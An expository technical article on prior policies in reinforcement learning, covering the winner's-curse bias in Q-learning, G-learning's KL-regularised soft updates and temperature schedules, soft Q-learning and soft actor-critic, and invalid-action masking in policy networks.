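# Choosing a prior policy in reinforcement learning: soft priors, action masks and maximum entropy

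## Policies, values and default behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and to adjust language models after their initial training. In its simplest form, the agent starts with no information about which actions are sensible, so it has to learn about each one from experience, even those a person would rule out at a glance. The designer often knows more than this, and one way to pass that knowledge on is a prior policy, a default set of probabilities for the available actions. The designer fixes the prior policy before learning begins, and the agent is penalized for departing from it. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, built a learning method around such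 a default and said it should contain everything the designer knows about the task and nothing else.

### States, actions and costs

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, incurs a cost c and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the cost and the new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. It can spread probability over several actions or, if it is deterministic, always choose the same action in a given state.

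In this example, an agent moves through a maze of square cells. The state is the cell it occupies, and the actions are moves north, south, west and east. Every move incurs a penalty of 1, so shorter routes have a lower total penalty. In the cells that matter here, moving east usually runs into a wall, so the agent stays where it is and still incurs the penalty. In a few of these cells the wall has a door, and moving east through it leads to a much shorter way out. The designer knows that doors exist but not where they are.

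An action with a low cost now can lead to high costs later, so the agent needs a way to add up costs over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.95, the figure Fox and colleagues used, a cost of 1 twenty steps ahead counts as about 0.36. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of γ with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 at the far end. With γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction elsewhere. With γ = 1, both directions from the middle cell are worth the same, because the agent can turn round and collect the reward later. With γ = 0.9, heading for the goal is worth 1 in the nearest cell, 0.9 in the next and 0.81 in the farthest, and the agent takes the shortest path.

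Murphy's corridor uses rewards, while the maze uses costs. In most papers the agent maximises rewards, but in Fox and colleagues' work it minimises costs. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a maximum in one convention is a minimum in the other, and overestimating a value in the reward convention is the same as underestimating a cost.

Two functions summarise the future under a given policy. The value V^π(s) is the expected total of discounted costs when the agent starts in s and follows π. The state-action value fixes the first action as well:

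Q^π(s,a) = E[c | s,a] + γ E[V^π(s′) | s,a]

This is the expected cost of taking a now and following π afterwards. Q\* denotes the values of the best possible policy. An agent that had Q\* could act optimally by taking the action with the lowest Q\* in every state.

### Learning the values from experience

If the agent knew the probabilities behind every move, it could compute Q\* directly. Usually it does not, and Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q\* from experience instead. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step it revises one entry:

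Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ c + γ min Q(s′,a′) ]

The minimum is over all actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. The term in square brackets, the target, adds the cost just observed to the estimated cost of the best action from the new state. The agent thus corrects one estimate with another, which researchers call bootstrapping. In Murphy's corridor, with α = 1 and a table of zeros, the first run that reaches the goal sets the nearest cell's entry to 1. The second run sets the middle cell's entry to 0.9, and the third sets the farthest cell's to 0.81. Both information about the goal and errors in the estimates move back through the table one cell at a time.

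The estimates converge to Q\* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and lowers the learning rate at a suitable pace. To keep trying everything, it must sometimes choose actions it estimates to be worse. In a common scheme, ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Convergence describes the long run, but Fox and colleagues wanted a default policy because of what happens early in learning, when each entry in the table rests on a handful of noisy observations.

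### The winner's curse

Suppose two actions in some state both have a true future cost of 10, and the agent's estimate of each is independently either 8 or 12, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the smaller of the two averages 9, because it is 12 only when both come out high, which happens one time in four, and 8 otherwise. With four such actions, the average minimum falls to 8.25. The Q-learning target contains this minimum, so it underestimates the future cost on average.

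In general terms, if the estimates are unbiased but noisy, Jensen's inequality (a theorem about averages of curved functions) gives

E[ min Q(s,a) ] ≤ min Q\*(s,a)

with both minima over actions. More actions leave more room for a lucky error. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, derives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, assuming normally distributed errors.

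Economists call this effect the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971 after looking at auctions of drilling rights (recounted in Thaler, 1988). Each company's estimate of a site may be accurate on average, but the company with the most optimistic estimate wins, and it tends to find less oil than it paid for. Q-learning has a similar bias because each update uses the highest estimated action value, which tends to be too high.

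Fox and colleagues point out that the harm depends on the gap in value between the best action and its rival. The harm is greatest when the gap is about the same size as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent still ranks the two actions correctly, and if it is much smaller, the wrong choice is nearly as good as the right one. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse because an over-optimistic value for one state raises the estimated values of the actions that lead there, so even a clearly bad action can come to look like the best one.

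A small example from Sutton and Barto, which Murphy reproduces, shows this. From state A the agent can go right, which ends the episode with reward 0, or left to state B. B has many actions, each with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going left loses 0.1 on average. After a few tries, though, at least one action at B will have given a high reward by luck, and Q-learning can come to prefer left because of it. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, ran this example ten times from the same starting table and found that optimistic errors stayed larger for longer than pessimistic ones. Lee also proved a separate upper bound for each kind of error, and the bound for optimistic errors declines more slowly. Because these are only upper bounds, an individual run need not show the difference.

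The bias shrinks with more data. It can even help to correct itself, because an agent that mostly follows its own estimates will visit the states it overestimates, gather observations there and correct the estimates. But this takes time, because the agent commits early to bad choices and must later unlearn them. The problem persists in larger systems. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes overestimation as pervasive, including in deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network.

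Nagarajan and colleagues' remedy builds on Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010. The agent trains two sets of estimates, picks the best action with one and takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first set is less likely to reach the target. Across 57 Atari games, their version overestimated less and scored better in aggregate than Double DQN, the usual adaptation, which trains only one network. Other researchers replace the hard maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that gives the most weight to the action with the highest estimate. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes these methods and reports theoretical results on how far they reduce the bias.

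Fox and colleagues' method, G-learning, is one of the softer methods, and one of their experiments shows why a default policy might help. They used an 8 by 8 grid with walls, a goal and random slides after each move, and averaged 100 runs of 250,000 updates each. They compared Q-learning with a variant whose target assumes that the next action will be drawn from a fixed default, here the uniform distribution over all moves, rather than being the best available. In every version of the grid, the variant did better than Q-learning at first and fell behind later, as its estimates settled on the costs of moving at random. Its target averages the estimated costs of all actions, so an estimate that is too low by chance has much less influence than in Q-learning, which takes the minimum. G-learning therefore begins near the default and moves away from it as evidence accumulates.

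### Measuring commitment and departure

To penalize an agent for departing from its default policy, we need to measure how far it has departed. Two quantities from information theory measure this, and *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) reviews their many uses in the field.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = − Σ p(a) log p(a)

For the four moves in the maze, the uniform distribution gives each move probability 0.25. Its entropy is log 4 (about 1.39 with natural logarithms), the maximum for four actions. A policy that always goes north has entropy 0. A distribution that gives north, south and west 0.33 each and east 0.01 has an entropy of about 1.14.

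The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, in this case the agent's policy π and the prior policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ]

If the prior is the distribution with 0.01 on east, an agent that always goes east has a divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.61. An agent that never goes east and divides its moves evenly among the other three directions has a divergence of about 0.01. This prior therefore penalises relying on east far more than ignoring it, but the penalty is finite. If the designer had given east a probability of zero, any use of east would have made the divergence infinite, because the fraction would have had a zero denominator. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It is also asymmetric, so swapping π and ρ generally changes its value. Fox and colleagues call the logarithm for a single action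 its information cost, and the KL divergence is the average of that cost under the policy.

### Never useful, or usually harmful

The uniform default in the grid experiment contained no knowledge of the maze. Fox and colleagues briefly discuss the case where the designer does know something. They write that a correct prior can speed up learning and an incorrect one can hinder it, so the designer should pick a prior that "represents all of our prior knowledge, but nothing more". Citing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they identify this prior as the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with that knowledge.

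Fox and colleagues give the example of moving into a wall. If the move is never good, the designer can remove it from the available actions in both Q-learning and G-learning. If it is usually but not always harmful, giving it a lower prior probability expresses this knowledge better than removing it. Fox and colleagues add that Q-learning cannot use this softer kind of knowledge. That is true of the basic algorithm, but a designer can also put soft knowledge into the rewards, as Murphy notes in describing reward shaping. Fox and colleagues argued for the softer prior but did not test it, since every experiment in their paper used a uniform prior.

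In Fox and colleagues' grid, a blocked move leaves the agent trying to stay put, but a random slide may then carry it into a neighbouring square, so bumping into a wall sometimes turns out well by luck. Suppose that north, south and west each have an estimated cost of 10, and that east, after one lucky bump, has an estimate of 6. Taking the minimum gives 6, averaging under the uniform default gives 9, and averaging under the default with probability 0.01 on east gives 9.96, close to the true best cost of 10. If the cell is instead one of the rare ones with a door, and 6 is correct, the same default still gives 9.96, and the agent will underrate the door until it has enough evidence to move away from the default.

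A designer who knows that moving east usually fails can use this in three ways. An action mask sets the probability of east to zero wherever the rule applies, so the agent can't go east even where there is a door. A reward penalty keeps east available but lowers the reward each time the agent takes it, which changes the agent's task. A soft prior gives east a low but nonzero probability and penalizes the agent for choosing it more often than that, without changing the maze's own rewards.

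The word "prior" can mislead, because a prior policy is a distribution over actions, whereas a Bayesian prior is a distribution over possible facts, such as whether a given cell has a door. A prior policy need not express a belief, so a designer who sets ρ(east|s) = 0.01 is not necessarily claiming that one cell in a hundred has a door. A designer could be certain that a maze has no doors and still give the four moves equal probability, because bumping into walls does little harm and the uniform default takes no effort to write.

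## How a prior policy changes what the agent learns

After choosing a prior policy, the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize the agent for departing from it. In the maze, task cost is measured in steps, while the information cost of an action, log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)), has no unit. Fox and colleagues put the two on one scale by multiplying the information cost by 1/β, where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature, a term from physics. At β = 0.5, an information cost of 1 counts as much as two steps. At β = 10, it counts as much as a tenth of a step.

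The agent then minimises the discounted sum of both costs, which Fox and colleagues call the free energy:

F^π(s) = Σ γ^t E[ c_t + (1/β) log( π(a_t|s_t) / ρ(a_t|s_t) ) ]

The sum starts in state s at t = 0 and includes the penalties the agent will incur later, so the agent has a reason to avoid states where it would have to be selective about its actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this kind of objective with Boltzmann exploration, an older method that randomises the current choice but doesn't account for how random later choices can be.

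As with V and Q, it helps to have a second function that fixes the first action:

G^π(s,a) = E[c | s,a] + γ E[F^π(s′) | s,a]

G includes the task cost of a and all later costs and penalties, but not the information cost of a itself, because a is already given.

### Solving for the policy

Suppose the G values in some state are known. The agent has to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that minimise

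Σ π(a|s) [ G(s,a) + (1/β) log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) ]

The first term alone would put all the probability on the action with the lowest G, and the second alone would reproduce ρ. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, we add a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero:

G(s,a) + (1/β) [ log( π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(a|s) gives log ρ(a|s) − βG(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating and normalising gives the policy:

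π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp(−βG(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ ρ(a|s) exp(−βG(s,a))

Researchers who train language models use the same formula but often write the penalty's weight as β, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026).

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that the policy is the minimum. An identity in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Rewritten for costs, it holds for any distribution μ over the actions:

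Σ μ(a) G(s,a) + (1/β) KL(μ‖ρ) = −(1/β) log Z(s) + (1/β) KL(μ‖π)

The left side is the value of the objective when the agent acts according to μ. On the right, only the last term depends on μ, and it is zero when μ equals π and positive otherwise. So π is the only minimizer, and any other distribution μ gives a value exactly (1/β) KL(μ‖π) higher.

The role of the prior is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

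π(a|s) / π(b|s) = [ ρ(a|s) / ρ(b|s) ] × exp( β [ G(s,b) − G(s,a) ] )

The prior ρ sets the starting odds of choosing action a over action b, and each unit by which a's value exceeds b's multiplies those odds by e^β. If ρ gives an action probability zero, its odds stay at zero however high its value.

The formula looks like Bayes's rule, and Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) explain the connection in *Entropy regularized reinforcement learning using large deviation theory*. They start with the distribution of whole trajectories under the prior policy and condition on an artificial event, "optimal at every step", which becomes less probable as costs accumulate. Each trajectory's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(−β × total cost). In a random environment, this conditioning also makes lucky outcomes more likely, even though the agent cannot bring them about. Arriojas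 and colleagues therefore distinguish a constrained version, in which the environment's probabilities stay fixed and only the policy changes. G-learning solves a problem of this constrained kind.

### A soft minimum

With the best policy in place, the free energy of a state simplifies to

F(s) = −(1/β) log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(−βG(s,a))

This is a soft minimum, which always lies between the lowest G in the state and the average of G under the prior. In the earlier maze cell, the estimated cost is 6 for east and 10 for north, south and west. With a uniform prior, the table gives the probability of moving east and the soft minimum for several values of β.

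| β | π(east) | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.25 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 8.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 7.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 6.14 |
| very large | 1.00 | 6.00 |

At β = 0.5, the agent's moves have an average G of 7.155, and the penalty for favouring east is 0.936. At β = 10, the agent almost always goes east, but the soft minimum is still 0.14 above 6 because giving up the other three moves adds a penalty of (1/10) × log 4.

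As β approaches zero, the penalty for departing from the prior dominates and the policy turns into the prior. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the soft minimum becomes the ordinary minimum of Q-learning. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) adds that the minimum runs only over actions to which the prior gives a probability above zero, a restriction that has no effect when the prior is uniform. A large enough β therefore recovers the unrestricted problem under a soft prior, but actions with zero prior probability stay excluded at every β.

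### The G-learning update

Fox and colleagues' learning rule is Q-learning with the minimum in the target replaced by the soft minimum:

G(s,a) ← (1 − α) G(s,a) + α [ c − (γ/β) log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(−βG(s′,a′)) ]

To apply the rule, the agent needs the observed cost, the new state and its current table. Like Q-learning, the rule is off-policy, meaning the agent can learn from actions chosen by another policy.

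The estimates converge because updating two different tables brings them closer together. Suppose every entry of each table is replaced at once by its expected target, and the entries of the two tables initially differ by at most d. If both updates use the same fixed policy to average over the next actions, the new entries differ only through that average, which is multiplied by γ, so they differ by at most γd. The same bound holds in G-learning, where each update uses the policy that is best for its own table. Wherever one table's new entry is lower, updating the other table with the same policy would give a value at most γd higher, and the other table's own best policy can only lower that value. The update is therefore a contraction. At γ = 0.95, fourteen rounds cut the largest difference at least in half, and with repeated updates all starting tables approach the same solution, G\*.

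In practice, each update uses one observed cost and one observed next state instead of expectations. The resulting noise averages to zero, so G converges to G\* with probability 1 under the same conditions as in Q-learning. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same contraction result for bounded rewards and any reference policy, and proves that the optimal policy is unique.

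Fox and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed β. The limit G\* includes the penalty for departing from the prior, so it isn't Q\*. To end up with Q\* for the maze, an agent has to raise β as it learns, and the theorem does not cover a changing β.

### How fast to raise β

Early in learning, a large β recreates the winner's curse, and late in learning, a small β holds the agent back. Fox and colleagues argue that a right value of β exists at every moment. Suppose the current estimates are unbiased. With β near zero, the target averages over all the next actions, good and bad, so it is too high. With a very large β, the target takes the lowest noisy estimate, so on average it is too low. The target falls continuously as β rises, so some β in between gives an unbiased target.

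The argument does not give a value for that β, and finding it would require knowing the true values. For two actions, there is a formula, which Fox derived in 2019 and *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports. If the agent's uncertainty about the gap between the two action values is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the unbiased choice is β = 2μ/σ². With a mean gap of 1 and a variance of 4, β should be 0.5. With ten times as many independent observations and the same mean, the variance drops to 0.4 and β should be 5.

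The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so by this formula β should grow in proportion to that number. This supports the simple rule Fox and colleagues had already used in their experiments, β = kt, where t is the number of updates and k is a constant. They also tried making β depend on the inverse of the recent average error in the updates and got similar results.

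In an ordinary task, the agent visits some states thousands of times and others hardly ever. If β follows one schedule for the whole table, it may be far too large for the evidence in a rare state by the time the agent gets there. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives each state its own β, which grows with the number of updates made in that state. This was hardly a problem in Fox and colleagues' grid, because they drew states and actions uniformly at random, which gives every state-action pair more than 400 updates on average in a full run.

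*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) gives some theoretical support for raising β when a fitted function replaces the table. If β is small enough, the paper's error bound shrinks from any starting point in the chosen class of functions to a floor that depends on how well that class can represent the solution. β can then rise in stages, as long as the solution doesn't change too much between stages.

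### The prior as a reward

The penalty can be split into two parts that do different jobs. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

(1/β) KL(π‖ρ) = −(1/β) H(π) − (1/β) Σ π(a|s) log ρ(a|s)

An agent that minimises task cost plus this penalty therefore maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, (1/β) H(π), and a reward adjustment of (1/β) log ρ(a|s) for each action it takes. The entropy bonus does not depend on the prior, so the designer's knowledge of particular actions enters only through the adjustment. Because probabilities are at most 1, the adjustment is never positive, and it reduces reward most for the actions the prior makes least likely (by 4.61/β for an action with prior probability 0.01). *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) states this equivalence and uses it to prefer some actions over others.

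Priors and rewards are therefore interchangeable in such problems. A designer who replaces one prior, ρ₀, with another, ρ₁, can cancel the effect by adding (1/β) log(ρ₀/ρ₁) to the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that solving a task under one prior also solves a family of other tasks, one for each alternative prior that gives every action a nonzero probability, with the reward adjusted in this way.

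The identity also bears on Fox and colleagues' remark that Q-learning cannot use soft knowledge. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, proved a version of it for deterministic policies. Such policies have zero entropy, so the penalty reduces to an extra cost of −log ρ(a|s) per action, leaving an ordinary control problem that a designer could solve with plain Q-learning. The agent's costs would then include the prior's preferences, but the agent would still take a hard minimum over noisy estimates. The extra cost would also remain unless the designer phased it out, whereas G-learning phases it out automatically as β grows.

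Two formulations with the same optimum can still differ in how well an agent learns from them. In *Soft Action Priors* (2023), Centa and Preux derive the log-prior bonus using what they call the prior trick. They cite an earlier finding that simply adding this bonus to the observed rewards leads to high variance in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. The bonus adds noise because it depends on which action the agent happened to draw. One remedy is to average the bonus over all actions in each state and use that average in the policy update.

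With a uniform prior over n actions, log ρ is −log n for every action, so the bonus favours none of them. This leaves the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for task performance and for randomness. Murphy and *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) both note that the two objectives agree up to a constant.

That constant can matter when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Take a maze with nine available moves, a reward of −1 per step and β = 1. Under an entropy bonus, an agent that wanders at random receives a bonus of log 9, about 2.2, on every step. Its net reward is about 1.2 per step, so it gains by never reaching the exit. Under a KL penalty towards the uniform prior, the same agent incurs no penalty but still loses 1 per step. The two objectives differ by exactly log 9 per step, so the total difference grows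 with the length of the episode.

### Updating values and choosing what to try

A prior policy ρ can enter learning in two places. In the G-learning target, ρ weights each possible next action when computing the value of a state. A designer can also use ρ to choose which actions the agent tries, or use a different rule for that.

In the maze, if the designer uses a low prior for east only in the update, the agent can still bump into walls as often as its exploration rule allows. It gathers evidence about east at the usual rate but gives that evidence less weight. If the agent instead draws its trial moves from the prior, it avoids most of the bumps. But with a prior probability of 0.01, it tries east only about once in a hundred visits to a cell, compared with once in four under uniform exploration, so it may find its first door very late.

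Some methods tie the two uses together. Z-learning, a forerunner of G-learning, estimates an average over the next states that an uncontrolled system would reach, and the simplest way to do this is to let the system run uncontrolled. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) describes this as essentially a random walk, which makes learning slow. The agent can explore with its current best policy instead, but it must then reweight each observation by how much more or less likely that transition would have been without control, which requires knowing the uncontrolled probabilities. G-learning avoids this problem because its table has a separate entry for each action. The sum over ρ(a′|s′) in the target is calculated from stored values, so the agent has to take each action often enough, but not in the proportions given by ρ.

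Agents had used soft policies of the form exp(−βQ) for exploration long before 2015, but Fox and colleagues believed theirs was the first method of its type to use such a policy explicitly in the value update. Their grid experiments did not use the prior for exploration. Each update used a state and action drawn uniformly at random, independent of earlier draws. Every algorithm therefore learned from the same kind of data, and any difference in results came from the update rule.

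### The grid experiments

The agent in the 8 by 8 grid has nine actions, since it can step in any of eight directions or stay in place. After each action it may slide into an available neighbouring square, with probability 0.15 for each square directly beside, above or below and 0.05 for each diagonal one. Where all eight neighbours are available, these probabilities add up to 0.8, so the agent remains on the square it aimed for only one time in five.

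Fox and colleagues ran three versions. In the first, each step costs exactly 1. In the second, the cost is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In the third, every run begins by drawing a new mean cost between 1 and 3 for each state-action pair, and the observed costs vary around those means with a standard deviation of 4, so a single observation gives very little information about which action is better.

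"Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates" compared G-learning with Q-learning, Double Q-learning, Ψ-learning, updating towards the uniform prior alone, and the consistent Bellman operator, a rule designed to widen the gap between the best action and the others. It measured the average bias and average absolute error of each method's value estimates, and how much worse the learned policy performed than the best one.

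G-learning did better than the other methods on all three measures in both versions with noisy costs. Fox and colleagues do not claim the same for the grid with fixed costs, and they note that the advantage is clearer when there is more noise, as expected of a method meant to counter noise. They report that the differences are statistically significant but omit confidence intervals from their plots for readability.

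G-learning also had a parameter, k, that was tuned to each task. Fox and colleagues made five preliminary runs per task with different values of k and kept the one whose policy had the lowest cost. They chose 10⁻³ for fixed costs, 10⁻⁴ for noisy costs and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the randomly generated version, so β rose to 250, 25 and 12.5 over 250,000 updates. The best schedule was slower for noisier tasks, which fits the theory but means that a designer cannot use the same k for every task. Fox and colleagues answer that the preliminary runs can be short, and that a value tuned on a few tasks can serve a class of similar ones.

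Averaging dampens estimates that are too low by chance, which helps to explain why the agent that updated towards the prior alone led Q-learning at first. Near the goal, the averaged estimates can also rank moves correctly, because a step towards the goal shortens the journey even for an agent that will move at random afterwards. Further away, the cost of random wandering dominates the estimates, making them a poor guide to the cost of purposeful movement, so the agent later falls behind. More data doesn't fix this. In the maze cell with estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 6, the uniform average is 9 even if all four numbers are exactly right, while the cost for an agent that could always take the best move is 6. Q-learning starts with worse estimates, but its errors shrink as evidence accumulates. G-learning begins with the average and moves towards the minimum, which in the noisy grids gave it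 the prior-only agent's early advantage and Q-learning's late advantage.

All of these runs, and the cliff task below, used a uniform prior. They therefore test only whether it helps to begin with averaged updates and sharpen them gradually, not whether a designer can speed up learning by telling the agent that some moves are usually bad. Fox and colleagues base their case for soft prior knowledge on the form of the update, which allows any prior ρ in place of the uniform one.

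### The cliff

The second task is a standard one in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent starts in the lower left corner of a grid and has to reach the lower right corner. It moves one square horizontally or vertically, and its moves always succeed. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −5. After falling or reaching the lower right corner, the agent returns to the start. Here the agent does walk through the grid, using ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

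Q-learning soon finds the short route along the edge. It calculates values as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though the agent still explores. One of the four moves next to the cliff is fatal, so exploration makes the agent fall with probability 0.025 on each step, or about 22% of the time over ten steps. Expected SARSA, an on-policy method, averages over the actions the exploring agent may take, so it learns lower values for moves along the edge and keeps away from it.

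G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA did, although it is off-policy and its values don't account for the exploration rule. Its caution comes from the information cost, which penalizes the agent for being selective about its actions. Near the edge, a sensible policy has to rule out the downward move, which incurs this penalty. Far from the edge, the agent can move almost at random without falling, so it takes a slightly longer route to reduce the penalty. G-learning's values also converged faster than those of the other two algorithms.

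The chosen schedule makes this effect strong. With k = 10⁻⁶, β is only 0.25 after 250,000 steps, so the penalty for ruling out one move in four is log(4/3)/0.25, or about 1.15, which is more than the cost of a step. The agent was still under a heavy penalty when the plotted run ended. If β kept rising, the penalty would shrink, G would approach Q\*, and the route along the edge would again be rated best. An agent that still took one random action in ten would then start falling off.

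### Forerunners

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) had used the same penalty in a setting where it makes the mathematics unusually simple. The agent directly changes the probabilities of the next state instead of choosing from a list of actions. It is penalised by the KL divergence of these new probabilities from the passive dynamics, which are the probabilities if it does nothing. The best new probabilities are the passive ones multiplied by exp(−v) and then normalised, where v is the optimal cost of the next state. The equation for the optimal values becomes linear when written in terms of z = exp(−v), so standard methods for large linear problems can solve it.

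Z-learning estimates z from experience. Todorov compared it with Q-learning on grids built to have the same solution, using the same random exploration for both. The two did equally well on the small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on the large one. But Rawlik and colleagues point out that few real agents can freely rescale transition probabilities. Todorov handled ordinary problems by approximating them with tractable ones, and on a grid with random costs the approximate values closely tracked the true ones (R² = 0.986). G-learning does not need this approximation because it applies the penalty to the choice of action and leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged.

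Fox and colleagues took the term "free energy", and the idea of penalising distance from a simple prior policy, from Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012), who studied agents that already know how the environment behaves. G-learning applies the same penalty to an agent that has to learn from samples.

Ψ-learning, the method of Rawlik and colleagues, is the closest in form to G-learning. It also replaces the minimum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but it has no β and its prior changes each round. Each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy, so small changes add up and the policy becomes more and more deterministic. As this happens, the stored values of inferior actions drift towards infinity. Fox and colleagues object that an early error drifts in the same way and the agent must later unlearn it, whereas G-learning keeps a usable estimate for every action and controls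 the sharpness of the policy separately through β.

Rawlik and colleagues conjectured that, with a moving prior, their policy eventually becomes uniform over the best actions among those the initial policy gave nonzero probability. If so, the designer's initial preferences affect learning only temporarily, but any action given zero probability at the start is permanently excluded.

### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

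G-learning stored its values in a table. Fox and colleagues mentioned preliminary signs that its benefits carry over to neural networks but didn't include those results in the paper. In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues used neural networks in soft Q-learning, citing the earlier paper for the proof that the updates converge. Their robots choose from continuous ranges of movements, so the sum over actions becomes an integral that the agent can't compute exactly. The agent estimates the integral from sampled actions and trains a second network to draw actions from the resulting policy.

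Soft Q-learning drops the prior ρ but keeps the soft minimum, which becomes a soft maximum because the method uses rewards. Its objective includes an entropy bonus with weight α, which corresponds to 1/β. Haarnoja and colleagues also have a different motive. They want policies that learn many ways of performing a task, because such policies explore better and are a good starting point for learning related skills.

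Soft actor-critic, which followed in 2018, trains a separate policy network alongside the value estimates. This helps when the temperature changes during training, because the network takes time to follow the new target and so smooths the change. In soft Q-learning, the policy is computed directly from the values and β, so a sudden rise in β changes the agent's behaviour at once. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) reports that its temperature schedule made soft Q-learning unstable for this reason. In a 2026 review, Taricco still names soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic as the standard examples of entropy regularisation in continuous control.

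The theory behind these methods mostly doesn't require a uniform prior. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) relates the two families of algorithms using a KL penalty towards a reference policy. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that alternating between evaluating and improving a policy converges under such a penalty when there are finitely many actions, and treats the entropy bonus as a special case. The proof requires only one condition that the entropy version doesn't, which is that the ratio of the policy to the prior be well defined. This fails when the agent takes an action that the prior rules out. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* questions the choice of a uniform prior, because most actions in a large action space may be useless and pulling the agent towards all of them equally is hard to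 justify.

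## Action masking: removing actions from the choice

An agent that keeps its values in a table can apply an action mask by skipping the excluded actions. A neural network needs an extra step because it has a fixed set of outputs, one for every action in the task, while the permitted actions change from state to state. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give the example of the video game Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. An action mask keeps all the outputs and marks each one as permitted or not.

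### Inside the softmax

A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Just before this step, the mask replaces the logit of every excluded action with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸. The exponential of that number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The excluded action gets no probability, and the other actions share what is left in the same proportions as before. (Developers use the same operation to control which tokens a language model can produce.)

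If m(a|s) is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest, and l(a) is the logit of action a, the masked policy is

π′(a|s) = m(a|s) exp(l(a)) / Σ m(b|s) exp(l(b))

The masked policy has the same form as the G-learning policy, with logits in place of −βG and a prior that gives the excluded actions zero probability and all the others equal probability.

Huang and Ontañón show the effect on learning with a small example. An agent has four actions, a₀ to a₃, each with a logit of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. It takes a₀, receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. A policy-gradient method then changes each logit in proportion to the reward times the derivative of log π(a₀) with respect to that logit. The derivative is 1 − π(a₀) for a₀ and −π(b) for any other action b, so the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. If a₂ is invalid and the mask excludes it, the other three actions each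 have a probability of one third, and the gradient becomes [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The entry for a₂ is zero because the mask replaces its logit with a constant, so changing the original logit no longer affects the agent's behaviour.

The second vector is still a valid policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. Masking keeps them differentiable because, in any given state, it either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. The vector is therefore the exact gradient for the masked policy, which the agent follows during training. The theorem does not guarantee that it is also a valid gradient for the unmasked policy.

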